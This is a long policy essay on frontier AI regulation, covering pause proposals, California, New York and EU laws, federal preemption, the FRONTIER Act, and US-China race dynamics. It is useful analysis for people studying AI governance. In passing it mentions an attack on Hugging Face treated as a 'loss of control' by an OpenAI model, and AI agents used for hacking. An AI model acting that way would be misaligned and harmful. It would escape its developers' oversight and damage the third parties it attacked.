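OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity could also miss important abilities. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

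OpenAI's proposal is stricter than Amodei's in one respect. Under his fifth principle, a developer could make a model as capable as it liked, provided the model's safeguards kept pace with its capabilities. Altman and Brockman would limit even a well-aligned system, and they say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

But Amodei wants a public agency to enforce the rules, while OpenAI gives government no defined role. Altman says that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, but doesn't explain how. The statement sets no numerical limit, timetable or penalty. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". This is a good reason for common rules, but without an enforcer each company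 would still have the same incentive to break them.

Companies that agreed on rules among themselves might also violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If the leading developers agreed not to train new models for six months, a court could treat them as a cartel, even if they meant well. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, raises this problem in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. Amodei said in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

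A company can legally delay its own model, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies could obey it without making any agreement with each other. This gives Amodei's November plan an advantage over a voluntary one, although Trump had already rejected the September call for a slowdown.

### Regulatory capture, from the right and the left

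David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that suited it. *National Review* is similarly suspicious of companies that ask early for regulation. The worry is that rules with high fixed costs protect large companies. If testing and auditing cost, say, $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brought in $50 billion, but 10% for one that brought in $500 million.

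Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies that stayed small would be exempt, but a smaller rival would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor. A critic quoted by Hot Air adds that sample legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York use 10^26. Anthropic's published June proposal covered only companies that also had high revenue or research spending, a condition that would protect most start-ups if the final law included it.

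The speed limit fits the theory of capture less well, because it might hurt the leading company most, depending on how Congress worded it. If a company had to wait only when its model was significantly more capable than any rival's, the leader would wait 60 to 90 days while its rivals caught up. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader would lose much of its advantage. If each company had to wait whenever it significantly improved on its own last model, they would all lose similar amounts of time and the leader would stay ahead.

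The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a different reason to doubt the charge. As UA.News summarises his argument, real capture takes years and happens mostly out of public view. People are debating AI regulation in public, and most of them distrust the industry, so companies will find it hard to control the result.

However, Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft bill in Congress, which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This was much weaker than the blocking power that Amodei publicly proposed six weeks later. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, and an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that part.

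The leak is awkward for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company wanted to crush small rivals. A company with that aim would ask for rules that were expensive to follow, and these were fairly mild. The draft is better evidence for a different kind of capture, in which a company helps write rules that barely restrain it. (Anthropic may also have asked for what it thought a Republican Congress would pass.)

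Critics on the right mostly fear that regulation will protect incumbents and give officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who could switch it off. These critics prefer lighter regulation and more competition.

Critics on the left also think the proposals serve the companies, but they want government to take more control. Ramos, responding to the September essay, feared that an industry-run standards body would let companies judge their own risks and prevent real regulation. She wants an independent public institution with enough money and expertise to do the job. Greg Casar responded to the November essay by again promoting his ban on superintelligence.

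A powerful public regulator would satisfy Ramos but alarm Le Pogam. The two sides agree more about evaluators. Ramos asks who would select them, and Hot Air claims that many of the available experts have close ties to Anthropic or its funders. Amodei would allow evaluators to come directly from the government. Congress could go further by having an agency choose the evaluators, paying them from a fee on all frontier companies, and excluding anyone with a financial interest in such a company.

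### Are the measures too weak?

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they are strong enough. A company could meet every legal requirement for a risk assessment while disclosing little to outsiders. He says Anthropic already has one safety document to comply with California's law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The leading developers already test their models, so a law requiring tests would add little unless bad results had definite consequences. Amodei does propose a power to block models, but he would let a regulator decide which test results trigger it.

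A fixed waiting period is harder to manipulate than a risk assessment, because it depends on a date and a record of how the company used the model. But it might be too short. If researchers found a serious problem on day 80 of a 90-day wait, they would have ten days to fix it. The regulator would need to extend the wait for that model or use its separate power to block it.

Mowshowitz also questions why Anthropic keeps building frontier models. In September, Sacks argued from the opposite side that Amodei shouldn't be running Anthropic if he truly believed frontier AI could end humanity. Amodei answers that a careful company can push the whole industry towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit doesn't justify the extra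 speed, because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". A legal speed limit would reduce the need for this trade-off, since other companies would have to meet the same standards whether or not Anthropic was ahead.

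## Laws that regulate frontier developers without slowing them

The European Union and the American states that regulate frontier developers mostly require them to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious accidents. None has adopted anything like Amodei's speed limit. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and signed a milder one a year later.

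### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, then a state senator, wrote the 2024 bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked the developer every year. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. That rule could have kept a dangerous model off the market indefinitely, but it would not have limited how quickly developers could release models that were safe enough.

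Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Musk supported it, and Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto it. One of them was Ro Khanna, who now wants to outlaw self-improving AI.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. He was right about small models, but lawmakers could add rules for them and keep the rules for large ones. This objection can't have been decisive, because SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

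SB 53 requires much less of developers. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers. The final law has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

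*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But after the veto, Newsom had appointed a panel of academics, who recommended starting with transparency so that governments could gather evidence. The lobbying and the panel probably both had some influence.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Developers also write their own safety plans, so a company can comply by promising little. Newsom seems to have since decided that more is needed. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers for the state. These recommendations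 move partway back towards the bill he vetoed.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before two members of Congress released a federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

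### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is stricter than any of these. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

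The European Commission couldn't punish anyone for breaking these rules in their first year. On August 2, 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply.

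Europe postponed another part of the same law, the "high-risk" rules, which cover AI used for decisions about things like jobs, credit or schooling, and AI in products such as medical devices. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, delayed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

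In July 2025, companies including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral asked for a two-year delay. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in the European Parliament, wanted to cut regulation so that Europe could compete with the United States and China. Friedrich Merz, Germany's centre-right chancellor, and Emmanuel Macron, France's centrist president, also supported a delay. Social democrats and Greens worried more about weakening people's protection against harmful systems.

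Supporters of the delay also had a practical argument that didn't depend on ideology. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, so companies couldn't easily show that they met them.

The left-right divide also doesn't explain an earlier dispute over the Act. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly resisted binding rules for the models underlying products such as ChatGPT, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Macron led France, a social democrat governed Germany with Greens and liberals, and Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition governed Italy. France and Germany had young AI companies they hoped would become world leaders.

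### Have these laws slowed anything down?

No study has measured a slowdown in frontier development caused by these laws, and there is little sign of one since they took effect. California's law has applied since January 2026 and the European duties since August 2025. Over that period companies reported faster progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also suggested it. When OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back training, they gave security and safety as their reasons.

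This doesn't prove that the laws have had no effect on progress. Nearly all the leading American developers work in California or sell to Europeans, so there is no similar group of companies outside these laws to compare them with. Progress might have been even faster without the laws, but probably not by much, because writing reports takes staff time and hardly any of the chips that a training run needs. The largest effect may come later, if the Commission orders a company to withdraw a model.

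Europeans have sometimes had to wait for products. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could handle images from the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there. The companies complained mainly about privacy and competition law. Both had already built the technology and were selling or sharing it elsewhere, so the delay disadvantaged European customers without slowing development.

### Estimates of what compliance costs

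The best-known European estimates of the AI Act's costs date from before it passed. Researchers working for the European Commission listed the duties on high-risk systems, estimated how long each would take and multiplied the hours by typical wages. The Commission concluded that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of a €170,000 system, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law, used figures from the same research to predict that European AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

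The researchers replied that this applied a worst-case cost to far too many systems. The higher figure assumed that a company did none of the required work already, and most AI systems wouldn't count as high-risk. But both estimates are forecasts, and they are of little use for assessing frontier models, which cost thousands of times more and are subject to different duties.

There is better evidence about an earlier European law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The law affected the whole store at once, so other causes are hard to rule out. Still, a fall that large is a serious warning about rules that apply to every small developer. SB 53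 and the RAISE Act avoid most of that danger by covering only companies that train very large models.

The most quoted US estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

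About 94% of the estimated saving depends on the disputed assumption that state laws delay adoption. If they delayed it half as much as Wagener assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. CCIA counted 131 new ones in 2025 alone, and only a tiny share of them dealt with frontier safety, so even if the estimate is right, it is a poor argument for overriding SB 53.

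CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes the more modest case that conflicting rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses, some of which might leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. That problem is real, but frontier safety laws exempt the small businesses he is worried about.

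### The fight over preemption

CCIA wants preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress first came close to it in May 2025, when the House voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Every vote in favour came from a Republican. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it.

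On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had championed the moratorium and negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When she abandoned the compromise, it was clear that he would lose, and he voted with the majority.

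Supporters then failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump instead signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a group of Justice Department lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with laws that the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

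Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is broadly right, because normally only the Constitution, an act of Congress or an agency using powers that Congress gave it can preempt state law. But the federal government can still sue. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broader AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

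In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models. The block would have lasted three years, and states could still have regulated how people use the models. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and accept audits twice a year.

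Few people outside the industry liked the offer. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, also objected. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House also had doubts, because it was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

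### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It has three tiers of duties for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. All would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending in the previous three years would also need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed outside organisation would continuously assess whether the safeguards were good enough.

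Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is close to the comparison in Jones's models, where the acceptable risk depended heavily on the assumptions. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI model.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

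1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
3. After a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.

An order could stop work on one model for about four and a half months before the first renewal. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and people who deliberately disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders could slow development, but only in an emergency. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI would certainly have had to report the attack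 on Hugging Face as a loss of control. To stop the model, the Secretary would have needed to find that it could soon cause much greater damage than it did in that attack.

The federal bill would restore two things that California gave up:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
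| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly | None | Yearly for larger developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Ban on release | None | Temporary federal orders |

One weakness of the Act is that officials could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers could build equally capable models below the threshold, and they would have no duties under the Act unless Congress lowered the threshold.

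The July bill would have overridden state rules on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws affected. States could still have protected children and regulated how businesses use AI, which won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to Trahan's office. ARI preferred the July bill to the June draft but still wanted changes.

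A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, pointed out another problem. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state duties might survive, leaving developers with neither federal nor state duties. On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This would largely solve the problem, because almost any state rule is stricter than a federal rule that a court has struck down.

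With a floor, it can be hard to decide whether one law is stricter than another. For example, a state might require a brief incident report within 72 hours, while Congress requires a detailed one within a week. Companies might end up writing both, which is the kind of duplication that CCIA complains about.

The bill has not become law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him because he hasn't agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. If Congress doesn't act by early January, she will have to reintroduce the bill.

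### When party predicts a legislator's position

The parties differ most clearly over whether to preempt state AI laws with little or no federal regulation to replace them. House Republicans passed the 2025 moratorium without any Democratic votes. That September, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced a bill to block state AI regulation for five years. On the same day, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced one to make companies assess their systems for bias and other harms, as Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic and Republican Lawmakers Introduce Two Opposing AI Bills* (2025) reported. These positions fit the parties' usual views of business regulation.

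Support for safety rules for the largest developers depends much less on party. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a Senate bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. Two Democrats and one Republican chair a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members.

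A bill's sponsors are weak evidence of what the rest of Congress thinks. Lead sponsors often recruit equal numbers from each party to make a bill look bipartisan, and the FRONTIER Act's 12 sponsors make up less than 3% of the House. Votes in state legislatures are more informative because every member has to take a position or abstain. The original RAISE Act passed New York's Senate by 58 votes to 1 and its Assembly by 119 to 22, so most Republican senators must have supported it.

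Governors have often been more cautious about regulating AI than legislators of their own party. Besides cutting back the RAISE Act, Hochul vetoed a bill in November 2026 that the legislature had passed almost unanimously and that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She said it might violate free-speech protections, as trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had also argued, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Governors answer for their state's economy and have to defend its laws in court, which may matter more here than their party.

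Local industry seems to matter too. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, signed the letter against SB 1047 and then helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may prefer that Washington regulate his state's companies.

### States' rights

On AI, as on abortion, guns and car emissions, politicians tend to favour whichever level of government is more likely to give them the policy they want. Republicans have traditionally been keener than Democrats to leave decisions to the states, and many of them want states to decide on abortion, but many want a single national rule on AI. Democrats would like national protection for abortion rights but defend California's power to write its own AI laws. Republicans also want Congress to make states honour one another's gun permits, while Democrats defend California's right to set stricter limits on car emissions.

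They could still have consistent reasons. A company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so the case for a national rule is stronger for AI development than for many local services. Democrats can say they have always liked federal minimums that states may exceed, such as the minimum wage. Trahan's floor works this way, although she accepted a stricter form of preemption in July, when her party was in the minority.

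State legislators defend state power more consistently, whatever their party. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill resembled SB 53. Fiefia's bill passed a state House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

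## The Trump administration's refusal to slow down

The White House, which had called Fiefia's bill "unfixable," was just as firmly opposed to slowing AI development. After Amodei asked for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, Trump, Vance, Sacks and Johnson all rejected the idea within days. They gave several reasons, most importantly China.

### What Trump and his allies said

Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead. On September 14, in a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he said that robots were "not going to be taking over the world". Huang, whose company designs the most advanced AI chips, also considers the risks of AI overblown.

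On CNN, Johnson ruled out an AI moratorium because "China will overlap us", as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He proposed a meeting with the companies instead. Two days later, he said the companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

Sacks told worried companies that he would support them if they decided to slow down, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because customers and victims could sue them over a damaging cyberattack.

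Vance advised against building "Frankenstein" and complained that Anthropic's newest models could help hackers while other companies were desperate for defensive tools but couldn't get them, according to The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. In an interview that Arvinte (2026) relayed in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*, he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life. He worried more about the loss of privacy and about regulation that would shield AI companies from antitrust law and let them behave like a cartel.

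Trump, Sacks and Vance disagreed about why the companies wanted rules. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. The same rules could hardly both bankrupt these companies and protect them, although Trump and Sacks may have had different rules in mind. Vance accepted that Amodei was sincere.

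### The race argument

A careful version of the argument about China is that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to design weapons, break into its rivals' computers and speed up its own research, and might therefore stay ahead permanently. On this view, China would keep going even if the United States stopped, so an American slowdown would change who builds superintelligence first, but not whether anyone builds it.

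Amodei accepts enough of this to oppose a full pause. But the claim about permanent power is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a debate among security scholars. Some fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence with no gaps, and so make nuclear deterrence useless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such plans. Others expect spies to steal any advantage quickly. If Fearon or those who expect theft are right, coming second by a few months would matter much less.

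Rendall and his colleagues also think that a race carries three risks and that the argument for racing addresses only one, losing to China. The second is war. A government that feared, even wrongly, that its deterrent was about to fail might act rashly in a crisis or let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. The third is that people lose control of the technology, in which case neither country wins.

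### Racing to the Precipice

Competition can raise the risk of disaster even when every competitor wants to avoid one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

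A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1.

If there are two teams and µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Suppose both start at 0.9 and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 on average and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.009. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes disaster one percentage point more likely, an average loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival has the same incentive. Both keep cutting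 until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

The risk is higher with more teams, or if everyone knows how capable everyone is:

| Chance of disaster (µ = 1, e = 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. Information is dangerous because the leader can see how close its nearest rival is. The leader can be careful and still win only if the gap is large, and with two teams the average gap is just a third of the maximum.

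More rivals can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, so skill matters much more than cutting corners, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. With µ at 1, however, the extra teams raise the risk from 56% to 72%.

This model supports Trump on one point, since a team that becomes more careful on its own is more likely to lose to a reckless one. But it gives a reason to worry about his slogan. If both governments believe coming second is as bad as a catastrophe, each will accept a very high risk of catastrophe to come first. Halving the enmity in the two-team example lowers the risk from 67% to 42% when capabilities are public, and from 50% to zero when they are secret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust,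 sharing discoveries or merging projects.

The model leaves out repeated decisions, in which each side can respond to the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continuously choose how fast to go. They race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and going slowly are stable, so each firm will hold back if it expects the other to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a similar calculation for players who choose to be always careful or always careless. Both choose to be careless if a careless player's chance of losing everything is below about 52%, and careful if it is above about 92%, while either outcome can last if the chance is between those figures.

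The dispute about China depends heavily on the dispute about whether the risks are exaggerated. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to hold back, whatever its rival does. If both governments thought the danger was serious, each might prefer a deal, and the main obstacle would be distrust.

### How far ahead the United States is

Amodei estimates the US lead over China at 6 to 12 months, and *Agreements Have a Clock* follows the AI Futures Project in assuming six months. Neither figure is a measurement, and outsiders can't compare the unreleased models that companies in both countries use internally. The Straits Times reports that new models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.AI have narrowed the gap.

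A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, is about 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a six-month lead. If only one company waits, the United States loses less of its lead because other American companies keep going. A national slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead on either estimate.

The race argument is a strong objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone, but it gives little reason to reject most of the rules that Congress and the states have considered. Reporting an accident to a regulator within 72 hours, for example, would barely shorten a six-month lead. Johnson's warning about China is a fair reply to Sanders, but it doesn't explain why Johnson also prefers self-regulation to a law that requires audits.

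If American developers slowed down, their lead might also shrink more slowly than it seems, because Chinese developers learn from them. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that China would need 12 months to catch up with an American industry that had stopped completely. If China started six months behind, about 81% of its progress at the start would have to come from copying for that to be true. Nobody has measured that share. If it is roughly right, an American slowdown would slow China too, and faster American development would give China more to copy.

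Copying helps the leader only up to a point, because China would eventually pass the United States if American progress were slower than China's own research. The model also produces an uncomfortable result for Amodei, which is that if China keeps racing, a rule delaying the use of new AI models in research lowers the risk from American AI but raises the risk for the world. The rule slows the United States most near the end, when AI models are most dangerous, giving China time to catch up.

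### Whether China is in the same race

Rendall and his colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke it into one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that China should have a similar programme.

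China may have put more effort into other things. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that American restrictions on chip sales made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain. This may have made open models, which businesses can run and adapt themselves, more valuable. But a government that wants AI throughout its economy may also want superintelligence, so this is only modest evidence about its aims.

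The Chinese government has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown. On September 14 it updated its AI safety framework, mainly to protect its political system and critical infrastructure, and the new safeguards aren't meant to hold back Chinese companies. But the United States hasn't offered an agreement that would bind both countries, so we don't know whether China would accept one.

At their summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (2026). The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation" (2026). An incident channel could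 stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

As a next step, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments could tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. This would help them judge when to restrain development and prepare them to verify an agreement. But in Armstrong's model, information makes a race more dangerous, so sharing it would be most useful if it led fairly quickly to limits both sides could check.

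Even a good agreement might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that both countries keep adding chips during a pause. After two years of pausing, a country that cheated could therefore catch up in under six months, compared with 12 months at the start. The other side would need more inspections to detect the cheating in time. In the paper's example, after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. If they were half as expensive, the agreement could last about 32 months.

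### Selling chips to China

Selling AI chips to China is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country that wins AI wins everything. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now counts among China's military companies.

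This many chips could make a real difference. Suppose each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier chip-register example. Tencent's 150,000 chips could then complete a training run of 10^27 operations, about the scale of today's leading models, in a little over six months. All 880,000 working together could do it in about a month. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, China would catch up with a halted American industry in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the United States.

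None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of the administration's priorities than of China's progress. On November 16 the Commerce Department also issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

A respectable argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes customers away from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Restrictions also give China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Selling might therefore be sensible in a decades-long competition over market share. But it fits badly with the claim that a slowdown of a few months could decide the future, because a government that believed this would hardly shorten its country's lead to sell chips.

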